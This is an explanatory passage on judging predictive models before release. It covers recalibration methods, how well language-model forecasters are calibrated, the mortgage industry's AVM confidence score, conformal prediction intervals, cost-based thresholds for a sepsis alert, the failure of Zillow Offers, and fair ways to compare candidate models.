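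Berta and colleagues compared recalibration methods in almost 2,000 experiments. They mainly scored each method by the share of competitors it beat, counting the unadjusted model as a competitor. In 832 experiments where established models predicted yes-or-no outcomes from tabular data, the best method beat about 60% of its competitors and the unadjusted model beat about half, so recalibration brought no consistent gain. With newer tabular models, the best methods beat more than 70%. The gain was clearest for images, where the best method beat more than 80% and the unadjusted model beat less than 20%, though there were only 13 image experiments.

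Manokhin and Grønhaug found that recalibration can make predictions worse. They used log-loss, another proper score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. Platt scaling improved log-loss in 49.8% of cases, and beta calibration, a more flexible related method, improved it in 67%. Three of the strongest models seldom benefited from any method. Part of the harm may have come from setting cases aside for recalibration, which left fewer for training.

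Berta and colleagues found that Platt scaling was among the best methods overall when applied to log-odds, as in the formula above, but made the established tabular models worse when applied directly to probabilities, as in the widely used software library scikit-learn. A company can check whether recalibration helps its own model by comparing Brier scores on held-out cases before and after, and leave the model as it was if the score doesn't improve.

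Language models used as predictors can be poorly calibrated even when they rank cases reasonably well. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested language models on outcomes from 31 tables without training them on any examples. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72 but a median ECE of 24 points. Its probabilities for a given table were often all too high or all too low, which suggests that it could identify which inputs mattered but could not estimate how common the outcome was.

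GPT-4o-mini is old, but some newer models have similar trouble. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four current models for the chance that each of 675 cancer drug trials would run to completion. About 75% of the trials did. The figures below are for forecasts made without the number of patients enrolled, because the registry updates that number when a trial stops early, which leaks the outcome.

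| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from older trials | 0.50 | 0.193 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.113 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.142 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.83 | 0.150 | 0.146 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.72 | 0.258 | 0.162 |

DeepSeek's model ranked the trials better than chance, but until Fezzi recalibrated its probabilities, they were worse than giving every trial the same probability. With the full record, the model had answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Recalibration helped the other three models only a little. GPT-5.5's ECE rose from 6.1 to 7.2 points while its Brier score improved. This is another reason not to choose a method by ECE on a test of this size.

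These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on new trials, because the models had memorized many of the old ones. They could give the exact registry number of 43% to 69% of the trials from the design alone. The four AUCs were only 0.57 to 0.72 on 136 trials that ended after GPT-5.5's training cutoff. A recalibration rule fitted to memorized cases may also be wrong for new ones, so a company should fit it to outcomes from after the model's training cutoff.

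Language models can be well calibrated when the prompt contains closely related results. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks after seeing other agents' success rates. Their expected calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 points, though the test involved only a few dozen agents. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading models made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration. A company therefore can't assume that a model is well calibrated just because a competing model with similar accuracy is.

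A product can also misstate accurate probabilities when it presents them to customers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested language models that turn probabilities into words, and found that their wording was consistent but didn't match the numbers well. Giving the models better statistics didn't solve this. If a decision depends on a 12% risk, the product should show that number, not just describe it in words.

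### Correcting for a changed outcome rate

Recalibrating a model requires outcome data from the place where the company will use it. Sometimes the company knows only that the outcome is rarer in the new place. If that is the only difference, a short calculation can correct the probabilities.

Suppose a model was built where 10% of patients have a disease, and a hospital wants to use it where only 5% do. The model gives a patient a 20% risk. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

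1. At the old outcome rate, the odds of disease before looking at the patient were 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111.
2. The model's odds for this patient are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25, so the patient's inputs multiplied the odds by 0.25 ÷ 0.111, or 2.25.
3. At the new rate, the starting odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 0.118.
4. The corrected probability is 0.118 ÷ 1.118, or 10.6%.

Halving the probability would have given 10%, which is close, but halving is inaccurate for higher risks: the correction lowers a stated 80% to 65%, while halving would lower it to 40%. The correction subtracts the same amount from every patient's log-odds, which is the same as changing only the number a in Platt scaling, so the patients' ranking doesn't change.

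The same calculation corrects the probabilities from models whose developers deliberately included extra examples of a rare outcome in the training data. If half the payments in the training data were fraudulent but only 1% of payments are fraudulent when the product is in use, a predicted 80% chance of fraud should become about 4%.

The factor of 2.25 carries over only if the model's scores have the same distribution in both places for patients with the disease, and likewise for patients without it. This assumption often fails. At Tufts Medicine, for example, patients over 69 had sepsis more often but also set off far more false alarms, and correcting only for their higher sepsis rate would have added to those alarms.

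The hospital also has to know the new outcome rate, which it can estimate from a sample of local records. If it has no local outcomes, one option is the Saerens–Latinne–Decaestecker method, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists among the standard tools. The method starts with a guess at the rate, corrects all the model's probabilities for that rate, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats this until the rate stops changing. It works only if the model was originally calibrated and only the outcome rate has changed. A few hundred local outcomes are more useful because they can reveal other changes.

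### The Common Confidence Score

Vendors of automated valuation models (AVMs) have long attached a confidence score to each estimate, but each vendor had its own scale. One vendor might return "92", another "B" and another "High", according to Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity….Why the AVM Common Confidence Score Matters* (2026). Even when a scale had a stated meaning, a lender couldn't compare its scores with another vendor's "B". For example, *What are RVM® and AVM estimated values?*, from RPR, a property data service for estate agents, explains that one star means the sale price should be within 30% of the estimate 90% of the time.

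The Common Confidence Score gives the American mortgage industry a common scale for the uncertainty of home values estimated by automated valuation models (AVMs). MISMO (2026), the industry's standards organisation, gave the score final status on April 21, 2026, after six AVM vendors had adopted it. The score is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the AVM's value is within 10% of the home's true market value. A lender can therefore check whether about 90% of the values scored 90 fall within that range.

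Veros, one of the six vendors, presents the score as a replacement for the forecast standard deviation, an older measure of the typical size of an AVM's error. If errors follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 10% corresponds to a score of 68, and one of 6% to a score of about 90. Real valuation errors may include more very large misses than a normal distribution allows, so a vendor that converts its old standard deviations this way should test the result.

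Suppose a lender checks 1,000 sold homes that an AVM had scored 90, meaning that 90% of the estimates should be within 10% of the sale price. Only 840 are, so the lender has 160 misses instead of the 100 it had planned for. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The 6-point gap is a little over six standard errors, far too large to be chance. With only 50 homes, the same 84% would be 1.4 standard errors below the target, and the lender could conclude very little.

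Like the earlier margins of error, this calculation assumes the cases are unrelated. That assumption would be wrong if all 1,000 homes were in one city where prices had jumped. The lender also shouldn't run the test every day and act on the first bad result. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) warns that daily checks at the usual 5% level will almost certainly raise false alarms within a year.

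A harder problem is that the lender tested the score against sale prices, which are a noisy guide to market value. Suppose the score is right, so that 90% of estimates are within 10% of market value, and the errors are normally distributed. If sale prices vary around market value with a standard deviation of 3.7%, just 84% of the estimates will be within 10% of the sale price. Noise in the sale prices could account for the entire gap. The lender would have good evidence that the score overstates how close the estimates come to sale prices, but not that the vendor has broken the standard. A lender that may have to sell repossessed houses should still treat a score of 90 from this vendor as 84.

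Even a correct score leaves out things a lender needs to know. An estimate that is 11% too low counts as a miss just as one that is 50% too high does, though only the second threatens the loan. A vendor could also meet the definition by giving every home the same score. About 63% of Zillow's estimates for unlisted homes are within 10% of the sale price, so a score of 63 for every such home would be roughly calibrated against sale prices, but it wouldn't help a lender decide which homes need an appraiser. The lender should check that the scores vary, that estimates with higher scores are more accurate, and that the scores are calibrated in each region where it lends.

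The standard makes this checking easier but doesn't replace it. Veros's own chief executive advises lenders to verify that a vendor's scores meet the definition before relying on them. When MISMO opened the score to public comment in May 2025, it was still developing separate standards for testing accuracy and fairness.

### Conformal prediction intervals

The Common Confidence Score fixes the width of the range at 10% either way and varies the probability. A prediction interval does the opposite. It fixes the probability, say 90%, and varies the range. Conformal prediction is a method of building such intervals around the output of any model. For house prices, it works like this:

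1. Developers train a valuation model and then stop changing it.
2. They apply it to 99 sales that they didn't use for training, and calculate each error as a percentage of the estimate, ignoring its sign.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 14%.
4. For each new home, they report the estimate plus or minus 14%. A home valued at $400,000 gets an interval from $344,000 to $456,000.

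The interval uses the 90th smallest error because 90 is the desired coverage, 0.9, multiplied by one more than the number of calibration cases, which is 99 here. If the result isn't a whole number, it is rounded up. If the new home is the same kind of case as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the sale price whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This holds even if the model is bad or its errors aren't normally distributed, but a bad model produces wide intervals.

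The guarantee depends on the cases being exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. If prices have risen 10% since the 99 sales, the new home's error is likely to be among the largest, and the guarantee no longer applies. Splitting the data at random doesn't test for this. In *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023) studied 26,362 flats sold in Oslo in 2016 and 2017, but split them at random. Their intervals had close to 90% coverage overall, which is good evidence about other sales from those two years but not about sales in the following year.

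The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 sales the developers might have drawn. Long-run coverage with the set they have could be somewhat higher or lower. The standard deviation of coverage across sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and 1 point with 999, so a company that needs coverage close to 90% should use many more than 99.

The most important limitation for customers is that the guarantee averages over different kinds of home. Suppose three quarters of a company's homes are in cities and the rest are rural. If the interval contains the sale price for 95% of city homes and 75% of rural ones, overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but rural owners face five times the risk of a miss. The ranking argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a new home is a random draw from the whole collection. Once the company knows that the home is rural,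 its error is no longer equally likely to have any rank.

Without making assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible combination of inputs unless its intervals are infinitely wide. A company can guarantee it for a few broad groups by calibrating each one separately. Hjort and colleagues did this for Oslo's city districts, which brought coverage in each district closer to 90%. *pintervals* (2026) found the same benefit in simulations that grouped cases by American region. Every group needs its own calibration cases, however. A 90% interval is finite only if the group has at least nine, and with exactly nine it must be based on the group's largest error.

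Another approach is to let the width of the interval vary from home to home. Hjort and colleagues trained a model to estimate the upper and lower ends of the price range directly, then used conformal prediction to adjust them. This was generally the best method they tried, and it gave fairly even coverage across the city without separate calibration. When they used plain errors in kroner instead, the intervals were wider and the coverage was less even.

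Some newer models may not need the adjustment. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. On 81 datasets, these models' own 90% intervals already had close to 90% coverage, and conformal prediction added little. XGBoost, an older and widely used model, had the widest intervals but far too little coverage. Every model had lower coverage in the worst part of the data that the researchers could find than it had overall, and conformal prediction did not reliably close that gap. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated either, so a company that picks a valuation model by its median error still has to check how often sale prices fall inside the model's intervals, separately for each kind of home it values.

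## How much error a product can tolerate

The error a product can tolerate depends on what each kind of mistake costs, so no single accuracy figure is good enough for every product. Suppose a shop uses a model to decide who gets a $1 brochure, and each resulting sale earns $100. The brochures pay for themselves if just over one recipient in 100 buys, so a positive predictive value (PPV) of 2% is more than enough. But a company that buys houses at modelled prices and hopes to earn 5% on each can lose money even if the model's typical error is only 6%.

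### From costs to a decision threshold

Let B be the benefit of an alert for a patient who is developing sepsis, meaning the harm that a miss would have caused minus the cost of responding. Let C be the cost of a false alarm. If the patient's probability of sepsis is p, the expected gain from an alert is p × B and the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a false alarm costs $50 of a nurse's time and catching a case is worth $1,000, the threshold is 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8%. The hospital then accepts up to 20 false alarms to catch one case. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two amounts.

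A hospital can apply this threshold directly only if the model's scores are calibrated probabilities. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, as Tuttle and colleagues note, so the hospital has to check in its own records how often patients at each score develop sepsis. It should look at patients whose scores are barely high enough to trigger an alert, because the PPV for everyone flagged can exceed the threshold even when many alerts cost more than they save. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with a 30% risk and 300 with a 2% risk. The PPV is 9%, well above the 4.8% threshold, but the alerts for the 300 lower-risk patients catch six cases, worth $6,000, and cost $14,700 in false alarms.

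### The net benefit of a sepsis alert

Net benefit combines the correct and false alerts in one number:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ cases) − (false positives ÷ cases) × (C ÷ B)

The ratio C ÷ B is the exchange rate between false alarms and caught cases. It is 1/20 in the example above and was 1/9 in the earlier ovarian surgery case.

In the earlier Tufts Medicine test, a threshold of 25 flagged 650 of the 1,049 stays with sepsis and 3,832 of the 30,902 without it. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 stays, where a value of 8.4 is equivalent to catching 8.4 cases with no false alarms.

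| False alarms accepted per case caught | No alerts | Alert at a score of 25 | Alert for every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −19.6 | −289.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.4 | −128.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.4 | −63.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 14.3 | −15.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 19.1 | 23.2 |

The alert catches 650 cases and raises 3,832 false alarms, so it is worth using only if the hospital accepts about six false alarms for each case caught. Alerting for every patient would catch the remaining 399 cases but add 27,070 false alarms, or 68 for each extra case. The alert at 25 is therefore better than either no alert or alerting for every patient if the most false alarms a hospital would accept per extra case is between about 6 and 68.

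These figures make the alert look better than it is because they count each stay only once. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every hourly prediction separately, they found 24 false alerts for each true one, which they think staff probably couldn't sustain. A hospital that accepts ten false alerts for each true one would gain from the alert when each stay is counted once, but would lose from it when every hourly prediction is counted.

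Net benefit also counts every caught case as equally useful. Half of the 650 correct alerts came two hours or less before sepsis began, and a quarter came 45 minutes or less before it. If doctors were already treating half of the 650 patients, only 325 alerts were useful. Counting the other 325 as false alarms raises the break-even point from about six to about 13.

### When nobody knows the costs

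Hospitals don't know what an early warning of sepsis is worth, and companies seldom know how many customers a bad estimate drives away, so a formula that needs these numbers may just make a guess look precise.

Often, though, a rough range is enough. If some doctors at a hospital would accept ten false alarms per case and others would accept 40, they don't need to agree, because the alert does better than both alternatives throughout that range, as counted per stay. If their answers run from three to ten, the range includes the break-even point of six, so the hospital needs a more precise answer before it decides. It could also try a higher threshold, which would produce fewer alerts.

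A range of estimates for how bad each kind of error is can settle a choice only among the options someone has compared, and it may settle nothing if the plausible estimates differ a hundredfold. But declining to make an estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because a hospital that turns on the alert at 25 is acting as if catching a case were worth at least six false alarms.

### Who bears the cost, and which errors an average hides

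The people who choose a threshold are often not the people harmed by its errors. False sepsis alarms take nurses' time away from other patients, while a missed case mostly harms the patient with sepsis. Either error does little harm to the software vendor. A company that counts only its own expenses will tolerate too many errors that harm other people, so it should list who is harmed by each kind of error before it puts numbers in the formula.

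Costs also don't always rise in proportion to the size of an error. Suppose one valuation model is off by 3% on every home, while another is exact on 90% of homes and off by 30% on the rest. Both have an average absolute error of 3%. A lender that advances 80% of the estimated value can tolerate the first model's errors. But when the second model's estimate is 30% too high, the loan is 104% of the home's value. If half of the large errors are too high, this happens on one loan in 20. The lender should therefore set a separate limit on large overestimates.

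A model can also produce a gain overall but a loss in one group. At Tufts, the alert produced 3.4 false alarms per case caught among patients under 34, 5.4 among those aged 34 to 69, and 6.3 among those over 69. A hospital that accepts six false alarms per case caught would gain from the alert overall but lose slightly on patients over 69, for whom it could use a higher threshold.

Some companies may want a model to meet a minimum standard for every group, regardless of the total net benefit. Suppose a hospital requires the alert to catch at least half of the sepsis cases in each age group. Among patients under 34, it caught 19 of 54, or 35%, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so it clearly fails. To meet the standard, the hospital would have to set a lower risk threshold for younger patients than for everyone else. That lowers the total net benefit if the harm from a miss and the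 harm from a false alarm are each the same at every age.

A minimum standard therefore has a drawback, and the argument for accepting it is that a benefit to one group doesn't make up for serving another badly. The argument is strongest when the group had no say in the decision or can't turn to an alternative. It is weaker when the lower score only means that the outcome is rarer and harder to detect in that group. A small group may also have too few cases to show whether the model meets the standard. If the alert had caught 24 of the 54 younger patients, or 44%, the hospital couldn't have told whether the true rate was above or below half.

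### Zillow Offers

Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through Zillow Offers, an iBuyer (short for "instant buyer") business that made cash offers to owners, renovated the houses and resold them. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, more than twice as many as in the second, but sold only 3,032, according to GeekWire.

On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce, or some 2,000 people. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The $304 million averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 homes it held at the end of September, or nearly 8% of the price of a $400,000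 house.

That is a large error for this business. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that iBuyers typically resold homes for about 5% more than they paid. On Zillow Group's (2021) earnings call on the day of the announcement, managers said they had aimed to keep results within two percentage points of their target. Instead, the return on homes went from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%.

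Zillow's stated reason was that home prices had proved far less predictable than it expected. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, called the error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible", as quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). Zillow needed to predict what a house would sell for three to six months later, after renovation, and the Zestimate's record of estimating current values was weak evidence that it could.

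Volatility matters so much here because errors shared across homes don't cancel out. If the errors on 9,680 homes were unrelated and had a standard deviation of 10% each, the standard deviation of their average would be 10% ÷ √9,680, or about 0.1%. Zillow could easily have tolerated that. But if the market does 5% worse than forecast, every estimate is 5% too high, and buying more homes increases the loss. A test that measures the typical error per home doesn't distinguish the two situations.

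Observers named other causes, and several of them are compatible with Zillow's account:

- **Buying near the peak.** Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 of Zillow's homes. Zillow had bought heavily around the time when growth in home sales peaked, and was listing its Austin homes for an average of 7% less than it had paid.
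- **Higher offers.** Shareholders sued, and *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their allegations. They say that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors, so managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.
- **Slow renovations.** The shareholders also allege that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then took on less work. Unsold houses piled up, which raised costs and left Zillow more exposed to a slowdown. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and supplies.
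- **The need for scale.** Barton wrote to shareholders that the business could be consistently profitable only at a size that would tie up too much capital. Only 10% of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer ended up selling to it.

The court did not rule on whether these allegations were true. In October 2026, Zillow agreed to settle the case for $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The manual increases do seem to have happened, though. According to an appeals court ruling attached to its Supreme Court petition (Zillow Group, 2026), the company contends that it first disclosed them in November 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit.

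If managers add 7% to an algorithm's accurate price estimate, the company overpays by 7%, and no test of the algorithm will reveal the error. The company therefore has to test the number the product finally uses, including any changes staff make.

But the increases were probably only part of the problem. *One Year Later* (2022) reports that Opendoor, Zillow's main competitor, later had a nearly identical write-down per home in inventory. This suggests that anyone who holds thousands of houses on a thin margin is vulnerable when prices fall. It doesn't prove that Zillow would have failed without raising its offers, because Opendoor's losses came in 2022, when the market was different.

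### How a model with zero average error can lose money

An iBuyer faces another problem even if house prices never move. Suppose its estimates are equally likely to be 5% too low, exactly right or 5% too high. A held-out test would show an average error of zero. The company offers each owner its estimate, but owners know what their homes are worth and refuse low offers. The company therefore buys only the homes it valued correctly or overvalued, and it overpays by 2.5% on average.

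Cutting every offer by 2.5% doesn't solve this. The offers are then 7.5% too low, 2.5% too low or 2.5% too high. Owners accept only the high offers, so the company still overpays by 2.5%. In this example it has to cut its offers by 5% to break even, and then it buys only a third of the homes.

Economists call this adverse selection. It happens here because sellers have information that the model lacks. As the housing economist Bill Wheaton said in Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*, "The owners know what skeletons lie in the house". Zhang, Lu and Gui note in *iBuyer vs Agent* that iBuyers make offers too quickly for a thorough inspection, so they depend partly on what sellers tell them.

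Real owners will give up some money for a quick sale, which weakens the effect. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, or about $9,000 on a typical house. If every owner in the example would take 5% less for a quick sale, all three kinds of offer would succeed and the average overpayment would be zero. The data still fit adverse selection, because iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price and earned their lowest returns on the difficult homes they did buy.

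A quick offer is worth less to owners when homes sell quickly anyway. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a market where a typical sale takes 30 days instead of 90, about 80% of the homes that iBuyers rated as good and bought were low quality. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. They conclude that conditions favored adverse selection and that iBuyers should have bought fewer homes. They decline to speculate about why Zillow bought more.

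None of this establishes that adverse selection caused Zillow's losses. Owners also knew more than Zillow in early 2021, when Zillow Offers was helping the company to a record profit (Lambert, 2022, *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*). Selection could explain the sudden swing to a loss only if it became much worse over the summer. That is plausible in such a fast market, but a shared forecasting error and the higher offers would explain the timing at least as well, and no published figures separate the effects of the three.

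The mechanism can affect any product whose users can accept or reject the model's number. If a lender underestimates some borrowers' risk and offers them lower interest rates than its competitors do, it will attract more of those borrowers. A test on past sales won't reveal the effect, because the records don't show which owners would have accepted the company's offer. The company has to make real offers in a live trial and measure its error on the ones that are accepted.

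### Writing an acceptance criterion in advance

An acceptance criterion is a rule, written before anyone sees the results, for deciding whether a model is good enough to release. Without one, people who have spent a year on a model can nearly always find some measure on which it did well. A useful criterion specifies a measure, a population, a threshold, a margin of error and what happens if the model fails. The numbers below are illustrative.

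| | Sepsis alert | Home-buying |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of flagged stays in which sepsis follows the alert | Resale price minus purchase price and all costs, as a share of the purchase price |
| Population | Adults on the hospital's own wards whom doctors aren't already treating for infection | Homes whose owners accepted an offer, including any that haven't resold, in each city |
| Threshold | At least 11.1%, because the hospital accepts eight false alarms per case | An average gain of at least 1%, and a loss of more than 15% on no more than one home in 50 |
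| Margin of error | The lower end of the 95% interval must be above the threshold | The same, allowing for the fact that homes in one city share a market |
| If it fails | Don't switch on the alert; raise the threshold and test again on new patients | Stop making offers in that city |

The margin of error can change the decision. The Tufts result was a PPV of 14.5% on 4,482 flagged stays, with a margin of about one point. The model passes for a hospital that accepts eight false alarms per case, if the hospital is willing to count patients already under treatment. A hospital that accepts only six needs a PPV of 14.3%. The model fails there because the lower end of its interval is 13.5%, even though the result itself is above 14.3%. With 200 flagged stays, the margin would be about five points and the model would fail for both hospitals. At the same PPV, the model would need about 400 flagged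 stays to pass for the first hospital.

A company whose model fails its test will be tempted to relax the threshold. This can be reasonable, for example if the company learns that false alarms do less harm than it thought. It should then write down the new reason and test the model on fresh cases, because results used to choose a threshold aren't a fair test of whether the model meets it.

A company can set a limit on error, as Zillow did at two points, and still learn too late whether its model meets it. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers resold about half of their homes within three months and three quarters within six. Zillow's purchases more than doubled in each of two successive quarters, so by the time it could measure its error on one quarter's homes, it had already bought many more. When outcomes are slow to arrive, the criterion should also limit how much the company can stake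 before seeing them. A company that buys homes could cap the number it holds unsold in each city and raise the cap only after enough earlier homes have sold within the tolerance.

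## Comparing candidate models fairly

An acceptance criterion can rule a model out, but it doesn't determine which of several models to use. A lender may be choosing among three vendors' AVMs, a model its own analysts built, and the appraisers it already uses. The vendors' published scores are a poor basis for the choice because each vendor picked its own test cases and scoring method.

### How an unfair test changes the winner

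Suppose vendor B's automated valuation model (AVM) is more accurate than vendor A's for both suburban and rural homes. B's estimates are within 10% of the sale price for 84% of suburban homes and 64% of rural homes, while A's are for 80% and 60%. But A tested its model on a sample that was 90% suburban and 10% rural, while B used equal numbers of suburban and rural homes. A then truthfully publishes an overall figure of 78% and B one of 74%, and a lender that compares these figures buys the worse model. To avoid this, the lender needs both models' estimates for the same homes.

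The models also need the same information at the same moment. In Zillow's comparison, the Zestimate's median error fell from 7.7% at listing to 3.6% just before the sale. A rival with a median error of 5% on the day of listing would be more accurate than the Zestimate was that day, but would look worse if compared with the Zestimate's later figure. The simplest way to prevent such mismatches is to run the candidates side by side on live data, as researchers did with the two versions of the Epic sepsis model.

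Developers can usually improve a model by tuning it: trying many settings, such as how complex the model may become, and keeping those that work best on validation data. Suppose a company's own model has a P10 of 78% with its default settings and 82% after tuning, while a model it could download scores 81% and 85%. The downloaded model is better either way. But if the analysts tune only their own model, because they understand it best and want it to succeed, it will appear better, with 82% against 81%.

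"Equal effort" can mean equal computing time, the same number of settings tried or the same hours of staff time, and these definitions favour different models. Trying a hundred settings might take minutes for a small model and a week for a large one. The most useful budget is the one the company will have each time it retrains the model.

A model that skips hard cases looks more accurate than one that attempts them. Suppose model A values all 1,000 homes in a test and gets 850 (85%) within 10%. Model B values only 700 and gets 630 of those (90%) within 10%. On the same 700 homes, A gets 640 (91%) within 10%, so it is more accurate than B on the homes both valued. A also gets within 10% on 210 of the 300 homes B skipped.

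A comparison also needs a serious baseline, or it may only pick the better of two models that aren't worth buying. A lender might compare two AVMs with median errors of 6% and 6.5%. If it could get a median error of 5.8% by adjusting each home's last sale price for the change in local prices since then, neither AVM would be worth its fee. The baseline should get the same information as the candidates and a similar amount of care. The final Zestimate, for example, was less accurate than the asking price alone.

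### Blind tests of valuation models

AVMetrics, an American company, specialises in testing automated valuation models. Its founder described the procedure in a letter to federal regulators (Kennedy, 2023). The company collects recent sales, cleans the records, and sends every vendor the same list of homes at the same time, without the sale prices. The vendors run the list through their models with identical parameters and return the values within 48 hours. AVMetrics then scores the values against the sale prices for each local market, price range and property type. It sends out between 750,000 and 1.2 million records a quarter.

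Even if a test hides a home's sale price, the asking price may already be in the model's data, because a home that has just sold was probably listed shortly before. Wierks reports in *AVMs Take Center Stage as New Rules Spotlight Performance* an industry suspicion that some AVMs "snap to" the list price, which would make them look more accurate in such tests than on homes that aren't for sale. Wierks gives the industry's usual target as a P10 of 90%, meaning that 90% of estimates fall within 10% of the sale price. Zillow's published figures for late 2025 would meet that target for listed homes, at 95%, but fall far short of it for other homes, at 63%.

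In 2023, Kennedy wrote that AVMetrics had recently introduced a method that keeps listing prices from influencing the models. Wierks describes a larger version that the company was then preparing. Each month, vendors value every home in the country, more than 100 million in all, and submit the values to AVMetrics. AVMetrics waits to see which homes come up for sale and scores the earlier values against the results. Vendors can't look up the prices because they don't exist yet, and they can't infer which homes have sold because they don't receive a list of addresses.

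With this method, months can pass between the valuation and the sale, and in that time prices can move and owners can renovate. These changes raise every model's measured error by roughly the same amount, so they distort the error rates more than the ranking.

AVM vendors disagree about which test is right. Veros argued in 2025 that some current tests have built-in biases and misrepresent accuracy. It compared tests that use purchase prices, appraisals for refinancing and home equity loans, and values from before a home was listed, and called for tests closer to actual mortgage lending. That principle is sound, but it doesn't count against pre-listing tests for refinancing, where there is no asking price. Even for a purchase, where the lender knows the asking price, the AVM is partly a check on the price the buyer has agreed to pay, and a model that mostly repeats the asking price provides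 little check.

All these parties have commercial interests. AVMetrics charges for its tests, and its clients include lenders and almost all American AVM developers, so it earns money from the companies it scores. Kennedy reports that most vendors consider the newer method fairer, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a business that depends on their cooperation. Wierks works for First American, which has a reason to welcome the change because it offers an AVM that ignores recent information about the home being valued.

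The AEI Housing Center, part of an American think tank outside the trade, tested five unnamed AVMs on the same 10,000 randomly drawn homes in 34 counties, with values from 2018 to 2023. According to Wierks, the models differed more in how far their estimates jumped to the list or sale price than in anything else AEI measured, and some got failing grades. Giving models access to asking prices during a test could therefore change their ranking considerably.

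### Homes that a model declines to value

A home that one AVM can't value reliably may be easy for another. In an earlier letter, Kennedy (2021) described a study of the 129,000 valuations for which the best overall model had the least confidence. The second-best model gave high-confidence values for 38,000 of these homes, or 29%, and those values were quite accurate. In Los Angeles County, AVMetrics divided homes into nine groups by type and price. No model made the recommended list for all nine, and the best model for one group was often outside the top five for the next.

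A lender should therefore compare whole procedures, including what happens to the homes a model declines. In the example above, if the lender sends B's 300 declined homes to appraisers at $500 each, that adds $150,000 to the cost of B. If it sends them to a second AVM, it should score the two models as one system and always run them in the same order. Kennedy warned that a lender could submit a loan to whichever of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American buyers of mortgages, had overvalued the home, because each had its own AVM.

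Testers can also compare models at equal coverage. They rank each model's estimates by its own stated confidence and compare the errors on, say, the most confident 75%. Applying the same confidence cutoff to every model isn't equivalent to this. In Kennedy's example, one AVM limited to estimates with a stated error of 12% or less still valued more than 75% of the homes, and about 88% of these values were within 10% of the benchmark. AVMetrics found that the same stated error could mean very different accuracy in another AVM. MISMO designed its Common Confidence Score to remove such differences, but a common cutoff is fair only if each vendor's scores are calibrated.

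### Whether a small lead is real

Suppose a company tests two models on the same 2,000 cases and counts each prediction as right or wrong.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,720 | 80 |
| A wrong | 60 | 140 |

Model A makes 200 errors, or 10%, and model B makes 220, or 11%. The 1,860 cases where both were right or both were wrong don't help to separate the models. All the evidence is in the other 140, of which A got 80 right and B got 60. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

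(80 − 60) ÷ √(80 + 60) = 1.69

A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09). An exact calculation with the coin-toss probabilities gives p ≈ 0.11.

If a company ignored the pairing and treated 10% and 11% as results from two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.97 percentage points instead of 0.59, and p would be about 0.30. Pairing helps because both models get many of the same cases wrong. Without it, matching the precision of this comparison would take about 5,400 separate cases for each model. A company should keep every model's prediction for every case, because results can't be paired afterwards from the totals alone.

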